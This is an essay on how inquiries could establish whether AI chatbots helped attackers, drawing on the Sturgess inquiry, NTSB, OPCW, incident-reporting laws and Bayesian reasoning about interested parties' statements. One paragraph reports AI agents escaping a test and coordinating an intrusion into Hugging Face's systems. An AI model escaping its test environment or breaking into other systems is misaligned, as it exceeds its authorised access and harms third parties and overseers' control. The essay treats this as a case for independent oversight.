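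The public hearings lasted seven weeks, from 14 October to 2 December 2024, and closed hearings continued into 2025, according to Bevan Brittan's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry final report published*. Hughes published his findings in *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report* on 4 December 2025, more than seven years after Sturgess died. He concluded that the highest level of the Russian state, including President Putin, must have approved the operation, and that Sturgess received appropriate medical care, according to a minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry Debate* (2025). The German broadcaster DW reported that Hughes found some failings in how Britain had handled Skripal's security but did not think further measures would have prevented the attack. He made no recommendations, which Sturgess's relatives called a "matter for real concern", according to The Independent.

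The British government had reason to welcome both the finding against Russia and the finding that better security would not have helped. Outsiders can't tell how far either finding rests on the closed evidence. The Home Office, whose minister set up the inquiry, now holds that evidence. About 35% of the documents released from the open hearings contain redactions. None of this is a reason to think Hughes was wrong, and he did publish some criticism of the British state, but readers have to trust him on the secret parts.

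Secret hearings after an attack involving AI would create a different imbalance. The provider already has the chats, so secrecy would mainly keep them from the families and outside scientists. British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees secret evidence and argues for someone who may not see it. An inquiry into AI help could give the families a cleared advocate and a cleared biologist or chemist. It could also publish more than an intelligence inquiry can, such as the finding that a chatbot correctly diagnosed a fault that ten searchers could not, without revealing what the fault was.

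### Using the company's engineers without letting them write the conclusions

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, deals with the shortage of independent experts by inviting the manufacturer, the operator and others to join an investigation as parties. Their engineers help collect and interpret the evidence, because few outsiders know an aircraft as well as the company that built it. The NTSB does not let the parties send lawyers or insurers.

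Once the facts are complete, the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. The parties can submit proposed conclusions in writing, but they have no part in drafting the board's findings, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so a company can help explain an accident without the report being used against it in such a suit. Litigants, including victims, can still use the investigators' separate factual reports.

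In March 2018 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. Tesla joined the NTSB's investigation as a party. It then announced that the driver had received several warnings earlier in the journey to hold the wheel, and that the car had not detected his hands on it in the six seconds before the crash. Parties must not release such information without approval, and in April the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

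The NTSB's preliminary report, published that June, showed how much Tesla's announcement had left out. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the final minute the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds, and in the last three seconds it had accelerated. Everything Tesla had announced was true, but it had disclosed the facts selectively. In 2020 the board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that the driver, probably distracted by a game on his phone, had not reacted. Losing party status was a mild penalty, but Tesla could not end the investigation by leaving it, because the NTSB could still demand the company's data.

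The same division of labour would work for a chatbot. The provider's engineers could explain the fields in a log and help run the preserved model, while an independent staff decided how much the replies had helped. The NTSB couldn't do this because its remit is transport. It also hands the lead to the FBI when the attorney general determines that an intentional crime may have caused an accident. An AI safety board with the same rule would lose the lead in the cases discussed here, so its founding law would have to guarantee it access to the evidence during the police investigation.

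### When a government controls the site

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, has the technical staff that most inquiries lack. At Britain's invitation, it collected samples after the Salisbury attack and after Sturgess's poisoning, and confirmed which nerve agent the attackers had used. This work is much harder when the government that controls the site is a suspect.

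On 7 April 2018 an attack on Douma, a Syrian town near Damascus, killed dozens of people. OPCW inspectors did not enter the site until 21 April. By then the bodies had been buried, and the Syrian government and its Russian allies controlled the town. In March 2019 the inspectors reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker.

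Leaked documents then revealed a dispute inside the organisation. An engineer had concluded that two gas cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from the air. A second former inspector complained that the published report had left out important doubts. The OPCW's director-general stood by the report, and an internal investigation found that both men had breached confidentiality. Russia and Syria used the leaks to argue that the attack was staged.

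Another OPCW team, which member states had authorised to identify attackers, reported in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Syria had refused it access to the site, so it relied on earlier samples, witnesses, computer modelling and other evidence. It also tested and rejected the theory that someone had staged the attack. The later report is the better answer to the dissenters because it discusses their theory at length. If the OPCW had published the disagreement in 2019, with its reasons for rejecting the engineer's view, the leaks would probably have done less damage.

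The treaty allows a state to demand an inspection of another state, which cannot legally refuse, but no state has ever used that power. An international body for AI incidents would face a similar problem if it depended on governments' permission. Even with excellent scientists, it might be unable to examine a provider's records in one country or a seized laptop in another.

### Tumbler Ridge has an inquest with no date

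British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge shooting on 3 March 2026. A jury of five to seven people will hear the evidence and make recommendations, according to Global News' *Inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting will go ahead, B.C. chief coroner says*. Western Standard's *BC chief coroner announces independent inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting* reported that Baidwan said the scope could be very wide and everything presented would be public. He would not promise that this would include the ChatGPT transcripts. The Opposition News Network (2026), a partisan newsletter, reported in *As the Nation Mourns, A Coroner's Inquest Begins* that he also declined to say whether anyone from OpenAI would testify.

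The coroner's office has no financial stake in the answer, but the inquest will draw on the findings of the police, whose own earlier dealings with the attacker are in question. It will also have difficulty compelling the most important OpenAI witnesses to give evidence, since they work mainly in California. American courts can assist a foreign case only if it is before a "foreign or international tribunal", and a judge might decide that an inquest is not one because it determines nobody's legal rights.

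The inquest has no date. Baidwan's office planned to announce the details after the police finished, and in April Premier David Eby said their investigation was in its final stages, according to Narcity's *Premier Eby says investigation into Tumbler Ridge shooting has entered final stages* (2026). CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) shows that it was still under way in October, when the FBI announced the arrest of the alleged accomplice. The accused man's trial is due in December 2027, according to the partisan outlet Juno News' *Alleged Tumbler Ridge shooting accomplice requests release from jail*. If the coroner waits for the verdict, the inquest is unlikely to start before 2028. Long waits are not unusual in the province. Police shot and killed Jared Lowndes in July 2021, and the inquest into his death was due to begin on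 7 December 2026, according to Global News' *Coroner’s inquest to be held into 2021 death*.

A public inquiry remains possible. In March the province's public safety minister said a joint commission with the federal government was an "option", and her staff said the commission could call representatives of international companies with offices in Canada, according to CityNews' *Joint federal-provincial commission into Tumbler Ridge shooting an option* (2026). Juno News' *BC Conservatives join federal Tories in demanding Tumbler Ridge inquiry* reported that in October the opposition's interim leader, Lorne Doerkson, and the local member of the legislature, Larry Neufeld, demanded a full inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents.

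Doerkson can now call that inquiry himself. He won the election that month and announced his first cabinet on 20 November (Waters, 2026, *B.C. Premier Lorne Doerkson unveils new cabinet, reshuffling key portfolios*). Neufeld is one of his ministers. Doerkson does not appear to have called the inquiry by early December.

If he does, he will have to deal with the province's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged him to continue, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). A province seeking damages from a company shouldn't choose the people who decide what that company did. Adding the federal government would help only partly, because it is responsible for the RCMP, whose conduct an inquiry would also examine. The two governments could ask senior judges to choose the commissioners, and could fix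 the budget and terms of reference at the start so that neither government could use money to influence the result.

### What the incident-reporting laws would deliver

An inquiry body also needs to learn that a provider has relevant evidence. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, and the EU AI Act both require companies to report some incidents. The table draws on the definitions and deadlines that Sidhu and colleagues compare, and also includes the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models.

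| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for high-risk systems | EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The national regulator where the incident happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| What the company reports | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident", including one that indirectly leads to a death | A serious incident and possible corrective measures |
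| How soon | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days after a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; otherwise 15 days | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| What stays secret | The individual reports; the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Trade secrets and other confidential information | The same |

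SB 53 would probably not have required a report on Tumbler Ridge. The law could require a report on an attack only if the harm came from a "catastrophic risk", which is limited to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A shooting by someone who took advice from a chatbot does not meet these conditions.

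A chemical attack could fit California's definition, but the law excludes information that was already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The provider therefore has to judge how much uplift its own system gave before it knows whether it must report. If each piece of a chatbot's advice appears somewhere on the internet, the company's lawyers could conclude in good faith that nothing is reportable, even if the chatbot helped a great deal by combining the pieces. New York has adopted the same definition, so the same gap may exist there. It would be safer to require a report whenever a provider finds that a mass-casualty attacker had used its system to discuss the attack, and to let someone else assess the uplift.

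The EU's definition is broader because it includes incidents that lead indirectly to a death. It is still unclear whether a user's deliberate crime counts as an incident "of" the AI system. Like the log-keeping duties, the duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the EU's postponed rules for those systems apply. A general chatbot would more often come under the separate rules for general-purpose models.

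A reporting law cannot make a provider report an attack if the provider never connects the attacker to an account, which is a reason to let police and families file reports too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were mostly operational failures, so the share for attacks could be quite different.

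### Experts who need permission to look

The EU has also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts on general-purpose AI. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but it cannot compel a provider to give it access. It has to ask the Commission, which may then demand the information. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint panel members to help, and fine a provider that refuses.

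This may work well if the Commission wants an answer. If it does not, perhaps because it fears a trade dispute with the United States, the experts cannot bypass it. Requiring the Commission to answer the panel's requests by a deadline, and to publish its reasons for any refusal, would make quiet obstruction harder without giving 60 part-time advisers their own power to search companies.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed cross-border infrastructure for AI incidents in 2026. Tumbler Ridge is a good case for judging what such a system should do. Canadian police knew of the attacker's two accounts within five days, but the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents is still before a court. A faster channel for warnings would therefore have added little. Governments would have helped much more by agreeing to enforce one another's demands for records,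 but they find that kind of agreement much harder to sign.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay proposing to place evaluators inside AI laboratories. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators. The proposal was meant to control the pace of AI development, not to investigate attacks, but evaluators already working inside a company could be very useful in the first days after an attack. They would know where the company kept its records and which model version was running, and could report whether staff were preserving both.

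These evaluators would be a poor choice to decide whether the model had helped an attacker. Any who had judged the model safe to release would have a personal stake in the answer. Whoever pays them, they would also depend on the company for their working conditions and, without a legal right to stay, for their access. An inquiry should treat them as witnesses.

Outside investigators have done good work when a provider cooperated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About five weeks later, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The early account had described one system straying from its task. The new reports described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, and said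 700 of the agents had joined the attack. But nobody had died, and the records were of the company's own agents, not a customer's private conversations. A provider facing fifty lawsuits might be much less willing to cooperate. Perez proposes giving independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence needed to stop a dangerous system, and an inquiry after an attack would need a similar right.

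### Cost, delay, capture and prosecutions

A public inquiry is expensive. The Sturgess inquiry cost £8.3 million, according to The Independent. Western Standard's *Doerkson orders sweeping reversal of NDP policies in B.C. cabinet mandate letters* reports that British Columbia has a record deficit of $13.8 billion and that Doerkson has told his ministers to restore fiscal discipline. But an inquiry at the Sturgess price would cost roughly a tenth of one per cent of that deficit, and less than half of what the New York Times has spent on its litigation against AI companies. Dozens of families could use the facts it established.

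A narrow remit would keep the cost down. Emma Ireton, who studies inquiries at Nottingham Trent University, distinguishes forensic inquiries, which reconstruct particular events in detail, from policy inquiries, which look for wider failures and need much less detail. Whether AI helped is a forensic question about one person's chats, skills and earlier attempts. An inquiry that also examines gun laws, rural mental-health care and school security can treat those as policy questions and call far fewer witnesses about them.

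Delay is a more serious objection. If a report takes seven years, the provider will have retired the model by then and perhaps changed its safeguards many times. Publishing in stages would partly solve this. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary factual report long before it settles on a cause, and British inquiry chairs can deliver interim reports. An inquiry into an AI-assisted attack could confirm within weeks which records exist, replay the conversations within months, and leave the attacker's training and the police response until later. Staged publication would not speed up a provider's court challenges, so the inquiry would also need judges willing to hear them quickly.

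Critics may also doubt that any body can stay independent of an industry that employs most of the specialists. The NTSB uses the company's knowledge but excludes the company from the analysis, which works only if the board has enough staff of its own to notice when the company is wrong. Governments can capture an inquiry too, by choosing a friendly chair or writing terms of reference that leave out their own mistakes. The anthrax reviewers, for instance, worked under a contract with the FBI. If several institutions appoint the members and the inquiry publishes dissents, capture becomes more difficult and more visible, though still possible.

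Prosecutors have good reason to worry about compelled testimony. In 1987 the US Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity for his televised testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because the trial witnesses might have been influenced by what he had told Congress, even though prosecutors had tried to keep his testimony away from their case. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

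An inquiry can avoid most of this danger by starting with documents, which existed before anyone compelled a witness to speak. It can also consult prosecutors before it offers anyone protection, and hear the riskiest witnesses in private or after the trial. At Tumbler Ridge, public testimony from the accused accomplice and his contacts could most easily harm the prosecution. OpenAI's filter scores and model settings are much less likely to affect his trial, so a commission could start examining them now.

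## Deciding how much to discount a statement from an interested holder

People often have to judge a provider's denial or a prosecutor's allegation before anyone has tested it. How much weight the statement deserves depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. A stake in the answer usually makes false statements more common, which makes the statement weaker evidence but not evidence for the opposite.

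### Likelihood ratios

In this invented example, 200 attackers each used a chatbot, which gave material help in 100 of the attacks but not in the other 100. Before anyone makes a statement, the chance that the chatbot gave material help in any one attack is 50%.

Suppose a chatbot gave material help in 100 attacks and none in another 100. The provider denies material help in 95 of the attacks where there was none. If it is fairly candid, it might also deny it in 10 of the attacks where the chatbot did help. It then issues 105 denials, of which 10 are false, so someone who hears a denial should put the chance of help at 10/105, or about 10%.

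A more self-serving provider might deny help in 70 of the 100 attacks where the chatbot did help. Of its 165 denials, 70 are false, so a denial is weak evidence that lowers the chance that the chatbot helped from 50% to about 42%. Both providers deny help 95% of the time when there was none, so that figure alone does not show how much to believe a denial.

The likelihood ratio combines the two rates. Here it is the chance of hearing the statement if AI helped, divided by the chance of hearing it if AI did not. For the self-serving denial it is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. The rule for using it is:

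odds of help afterwards = odds of help beforehand × likelihood ratio

A 50% chance is odds of 1, so the odds after the denial are 0.74, which is a probability of 0.74/1.74, or 42%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal with a ratio of 1 neutral, because it leaves everyone's estimate unchanged, whatever they believed before.

The table applies the rule to five statements and three starting points.

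| Statement | Chance of it if AI helped | Chance of it if AI did not | Ratio | Chance of help, from 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid provider's denial | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Self-serving provider's denial | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 16% | 42% | 75% |
| The same denial after surviving an audit | 14% | 95% | 0.15 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| Self-serving provider's admission | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
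| Prosecutor's allegation | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 28% | 61% | 86% |

The audit in the third row exposes 80% of false denials and never contradicts a true one. Of the self-serving provider's 70 false denials, 14 pass the audit, along with all 95 true ones. If a denial passes, the chance that AI helped is therefore 14/109, or about 13%, which makes it nearly as reliable as an unchecked denial from a candid provider.

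The self-serving provider admits help in 30 of the 100 attacks where AI helped and in 5 of the 100 where it didn't, so its admission raises the chance that AI helped to 30/35, or about 86%. The candid provider admits help in 90 of the first 100 and 5 of the second, so its admission raises the chance further, to about 95%. An admission is convincing because false ones are rare, not because it is damaging, as people often assume when they say that nobody admits a damaging fact unless it is true. A stake makes an admission more convincing only if it reduces false admissions by a larger proportion than true ones.

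The prosecutor alleges AI help in 95 of the 100 attacks where AI helped and in 60 where it didn't. The allegation therefore raises the chance that AI helped to only 95/155, or about 61%.

### Where the guesses matter most

How likely AI help seemed before a statement can matter more than the speaker's honesty. If the attacker was a trained chemist and the chance that AI gave material help was only 20% before the prosecutor's allegation, the allegation raises it to just 28%. People who disagree after hearing the same statement may have disagreed just as much before it.

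The results also depend on the audit's quality. If it exposed only half of false denials, the chance that the chatbot had helped would be 27% after a denial passed the audit. If it instead wrongly contradicted 10% of true denials, that chance would be 14%, barely different from the original estimate, but a contradicted denial would no longer prove that the chatbot had helped. It would make help about 85% likely.

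How much weight to give an admission depends most on the rate of false admissions. If that rate is 1%, an admission puts the chance that AI helped at 97%, but if it is 15%, the chance falls to 67%. A company might falsely admit that its AI helped because its staff misread a log or because it wanted to settle quickly.

A provider's track record would be a better basis than a guess for estimating how often it falsely denies that its AI helped. Suppose investigators had established material help in ten earlier cases, and the provider had denied it in seven. That suggests a false-denial rate of 70%, but with only ten cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%, and the chance of help after a denial from 27% to 50%. No provider has a record like this yet, so for now it is better to state a range of rates and check whether the conclusion holds across it.

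A false denial can be sincere. "Material" is a matter of judgment, and a provider's staff may believe that advice available elsewhere could not have mattered. This kind of error is less likely in a statement that gives the number of conversations searched, defines help and is signed under oath, so such a statement deserves a lower false-denial rate than a press officer's general assurance.

### When silence counts against the holder

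A holder may say nothing. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) uses a seller of boxed apples to explain why silence can be damning. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. A seller with seven apples would do better to say "at least seven" than to say nothing, as would any seller with at least one apple to report the number they have. Buyers therefore conclude that a silent seller's box is empty, so sellers disclose the number. Economists call this unravelling.

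Milgrom proves a more general version for a salesman who has several pieces of checkable data. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will be vague only if buyers then rate the product at least as highly as it deserves. But buyers who understand his habits are right on average, so if their ratings are never too low, they are never too high either, and vagueness gains him nothing. Buyers reach these ratings by assuming the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

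By this reasoning, if a provider withheld a chat log after an attack, investigators would assume the log was as damaging to the provider as it could be. But the reasoning depends on assumptions that only partly hold.

| Assumption | Chat logs | Seized devices |
|---|---|---|
| The holder can withhold evidence but not falsify it | Reasonable if an outsider has early digital fingerprints of the files | Reasonable if an outsider has an early copy |
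| Checking the evidence is cheap | True of reading the replies, but not of testing whether they mattered | Often false, because examiners need special tools |
| Showing the evidence costs the holder nothing | False for publication; closer to true for a confidential examiner | False for publication before a trial; closer to true for a confidential examiner |
| Everyone knows that the holder has the evidence | True for a known account with stored chats; false for deleted chats and undiscovered accounts | True for the items that police list; false for the contents of a phone they say they cannot unlock |
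| Everyone knows which answer the holder wants | Usually true of the provider | Less clear, since police may want to blame the AI system or the attacker alone |

The fourth assumption is the most fragile. Milgrom's proof requires buyers to be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he left open the case where they can't. Dye (1985) examined that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, while studying why company managers withhold news whose release would not harm their business. If outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

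Even a little doubt provides a lot of cover. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and there is a chance *q* that the seller never counted them. A formula in Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, then gives the number of apples, *t*, below which a seller who has counted stays silent:

*q*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *q*)*t*²/200

The left side is how much the sellers who never counted raise buyers' estimate of a silent seller's box above *t*, and the right side is how much the sellers hiding their count lower it below *t*. If 10% of sellers never counted, *t* is about 24 apples, so sellers who count fewer than that can stay silent and buyers can't tell them from those who never counted. If half never counted, *t* is about 41.

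The same doubt makes silence weaker evidence in the invented attack. Suppose a provider would release proof that its chatbot did not help whenever it had some, and would stay silent if the chatbot did help. If a blameless provider is certain to have proof, silence means that the chatbot helped. If a blameless provider has an 80% chance of having proof, silence raises the probability that the chatbot helped from 50% to 83%. With a 50% chance of having proof, silence raises that probability to 67%, and with a 10% chance, to only 53%.

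Investigators have a reason to establish what evidence exists before they argue about what it contains. A sworn list of stored records, or a published retention schedule, makes it harder for a provider to claim that records it is withholding do not exist. Police can similarly publish an inventory of the devices they seized and state which ones they have opened.

Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, points out that managers reveal they had been withholding information when they speak up only after investors learn bad news elsewhere, to show that it is less bad than feared. A provider that responds to a leak by publishing milder passages from the same log likewise reveals that it had been withholding them, unless the leak was what prompted it to search.

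A holder may also have innocent reasons for staying silent. Bertomeu and colleagues model every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that only the holder knows, and treat missing evidence as the extreme case of an infinite cost. A provider may withhold a harmless log because it contains a bystander's secrets or because releasing it would invite demands for thousands more. Outsiders can't measure how strong these reasons are, but they can see that the reasons depend on who would receive the log. A provider's refusal to publish a log is therefore weak evidence about its contents. The evidence is stronger if the provider refuses to show the log to an examiner bound by confidentiality, since most of the innocent reasons no longer apply.

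*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling, the process by which silence comes to be read as bad news, breaks down when information is only partly verifiable, so that some honest speakers have no way to set themselves apart. A provider can use its logs to prove what its chatbot wrote, but not that the attacker would have managed without it. It is therefore more suspicious for a provider to stay silent about the chatbot's replies than about whether they made a difference to the attack.

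The form of the decision also affects what a holder discloses. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), unravelling can fail when the decision-maker chooses among only a few options. A provider that expects to win a yes-or-no verdict gains nothing by proving that its chatbot contributed less than the jury supposes. If an inquiry instead publishes a graded estimate of uplift, the provider has a reason to produce that evidence.

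Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few items of information. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better for the salesman than the weakest item shown. The same reasoning works well for excerpts from a long chat log. If a prosecutor picks 20 messages to show that a chatbot helped and the weakest is a vague remark about chemistry, the thousands of unseen messages probably contain little that is stronger.

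Heavier penalties may not reduce withholding. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who may have to pay damages to the buyer for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases. This result may not carry over to attacks, where there is no buyer, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger fine will bring out more records.

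### When opponents bring out the truth

Competition between interested parties can partly replace scepticism. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competing parties, because scepticism about what the parties leave out is enough. Competition helps a less expert decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but it is not generally enough on its own. According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, full disclosure requires at least one party to want the truth known, whatever it is.

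The party that wants a fact known must also have the evidence for it. If the chatbot helped, the victims' families want this known, but the provider has the log. If it did not help, the provider wants this known, but the proof may be a notebook held by the police, showing that the attacker had solved the problem before asking the chatbot. The parties become the informed rivals that the theory assumes only when they have access to the records.

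A prosecutor and an AI provider can share an interest, even if they seem like obvious opponents. When the prosecutor seeks a death sentence for the attacker, both gain from an account in which the attacker planned everything alone. In that trial, the defence may be the only party that wants the jury to hear that the chatbot helped.

Relying on rivals to correct each other also assumes that misreporting would harm each of them too much to be worthwhile. Vaccari (2023) notes that decision-makers can rely on well-informed rivals under that condition, but that it often doesn't hold. A provider that forges a chat log risks being caught if police have a partial copy. Slanting an opinion about whether the log mattered is much less risky, so rivalry should do more to reveal what the messages said than to settle how much they helped the attacker.

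Silence can be harder to interpret when it comes from rivals. *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026) shows that silence from the only group investigating a question counts heavily against that group, while silence from two groups with opposite aims is ambiguous. In the invented example, the provider had an 80% chance of having proof if it was blameless, so its silence raised the chance that AI helped to 83%. If a prosecutor had an 80% chance of finding proof if AI had helped, and also produced nothing, the two silences would balance and the chance would return to 50%.

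The theory so far assumes that someone already holds the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will look for it. They argue, as summarised in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), that a decision-maker can often reward investigators only according to the decision that follows, which gives a single investigator little reason to search both sides of a question. Evidence for one side would cancel evidence for the other and leave the investigator no better off than finding nothing.

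Suppose an investigator can look for signs that the chatbot mattered, signs that it did not, or both, and each search has a 50% chance of finding something. The investigator gains only if the evidence moves the decision away from "unproven". One search moves the decision half the time. Doing both also moves it half the time, because exactly one search must find evidence (0.5 × 0.5, twice). The investigator therefore gains nothing from the extra work of a second search. If two advocates each take one side, both have a reason to search.

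Police and prosecutors are not paid according to the verdict, but a detective who has announced that AI helped gets little credit for finding a notebook that undermines that claim. Having an advocate for each side is a remedy only if both can afford to search and can reach the evidence. If the families' advocate can see the chat log but not the seized laptop, they can search only part of the evidence. The version of the model in Beniers and colleagues also assumes that advocates cannot conceal what they find, but a provider searching its own records plainly can.

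Beniers and colleagues add that the order of the searches matters. Once one advocate has found something, the other may give up unless there is a reward for finding evidence that offsets it. Letting one side search first and the other respond reduces the reward needed to motivate both, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search. An inquiry could take the families' evidence of help first and then the provider's reply, if the records and the model would still exist when the second search began.

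### How courts treat admissions and lost evidence

American evidence law has two rules that people often confuse under the name "admissions against interest". Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. One exception allows a statement by someone who is unavailable to testify, if it was so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. An attacker's written confession might qualify if the attacker has died. A separate rule lets a party use its opponent's own statements against that opponent, whether or not they were damaging when made. A provider's self-promoting press release can therefore be used as evidence against it, but doesn't deserve the extra trust that a damaging admission does.

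The first rule applies only to the damaging parts of a statement. In Williamson v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court held that the self-incriminating parts of a confession do not make the rest admissible, because people mix true admissions with attempts to shift blame. Likewise, if a provider concedes that its staff should have called the police and adds that the chatbot taught the attacker nothing, the concession does not make the claim about the chatbot more credible.

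Courts also refuse some inferences for policy reasons. A plaintiff generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, because allowing this might discourage companies from making improvements. Accused individuals, unlike companies, have a privilege not to testify, and prosecutors may not ask a jury to infer guilt when a defendant uses it. Grossman's reasoning about silence therefore cannot be used against an accused attacker.

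How much lost evidence counts against its holder can depend on why it was lost. An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. For lost electronic data, Rule 37(e) allows this inference only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. Before the rule changed in December 2015, several appeals courts had allowed it for negligence too, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature. The drafting committee required intent because data lost through carelessness "may have been favorable to either party", as quoted in Utah Courts' *URCP Jan 25 Agenda* (2017).

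In the invented example, suppose accidents destroy the log in 10% of attacks, whether or not the chatbot helped. An accidental loss then has a ratio of 1 and leaves the chance of help at 50%. Suppose also that the provider deliberately destroys the log in 8% of attacks where the chatbot helped and 1% where it did not. Proof of deliberate destruction raises the chance of help to 89%. If nobody can establish the cause, the loss is still more likely when the chatbot helped (18% against 11%), and the chance of help rises to 62%. A court must refuse the adverse inference if intent is not proven, but an inquiry can still give an unexplained loss some weight.

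A judge can impose a remedy short of an adverse inference, such as letting the jury hear how the data disappeared. FBT Gibbons' *Unintentional Consequences*, a law firm's note, describes a Maryland federal case with "obvious deficiencies in the preservation process" but no proof of intent. The judge refused an adverse inference but found that the loss had caused enough harm to justify a lesser remedy. Judges do not apply Rule 37(e) uniformly, and *Amended Rule 37(e)*, a later Judicature article, counts more than 60 decisions that ignored it.

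The rule also has gaps that matter for chat logs and devices. It covers electronic data but not physical objects, so a smashed phone and the messages on it may come under different standards. It covers losses by parties to the suit, which can leave out a police force. It applies only if the data can't be recovered. If a provider deliberately deleted a log and police then recovered a full copy from the attacker's laptop, the rule would offer no remedy, though a court might punish the attempt under other powers. The failed deletion would still be as strong evidence of what the provider believed about the log as a successful one.

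### Errors in discounting

If a provider would deny that its chatbot helped whether or not it did, someone who thought help was 50% likely before the denial should still think so afterward. The most common error is to treat the provider's stake as proof of lying. Someone who thinks "they would say that" and becomes more confident that the chatbot helped is assuming that the provider is more likely to deny help when the chatbot did help. If a blameless provider could easily have shown evidence and this one offers only a denial, the missing evidence can justify more suspicion.

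A holder's stake in the answer is a reason to discount the holder's statements, but not the contents of an authentic record. Once an independent examiner has confirmed that a log is genuine and complete, the log deserves the same weight even if a prosecutor facing an election released it.

A subtler mistake is to count repeated statements as independent evidence. In the example, the prosecutor's allegation has a ratio of 1.58 and raises the chance of help to 61%. If a police chief repeats it after reading the prosecutor's briefing, someone who treats the two statements as independent will multiply 1.58 by itself and arrive at 71%. Five such statements, counting the original, give 91%, although the four repetitions add no new evidence. The same mistake can be made with denials. If a spokesperson, a lawyer and a chief executive all rely on one internal memo, counting their denials separately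 would lower the chance to 29%, when it should stay at the 42% that one denial gives.

A reader can avoid this by asking what each speaker examined firsthand. A police chief whose own staff read the attacker's phone adds some evidence, but if they read the same messages as another speaker, the chief adds less than a wholly separate source would. News articles that cite unnamed people are hard to count because two articles may share one informant.

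The opposite biases of the provider and the prosecutor do not necessarily cancel. If the self-serving provider denies help and the prosecutor alleges it, and neither has influenced the other, the combined ratio is 0.74 × 1.58, or 1.17, and the chance of help is 54%. That is close to even only because the two are about equally prone to false statements. If the provider issued false denials 30% of the time instead of 70%, the same pair of statements would put the chance at 33%.

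Two interested parties may also be biased in the same direction on a question nobody has asked them. If a provider warned police about the attacker too late and the police then ignored the warning, neither has much reason to mention it, and no weighting of their statements will reveal it.
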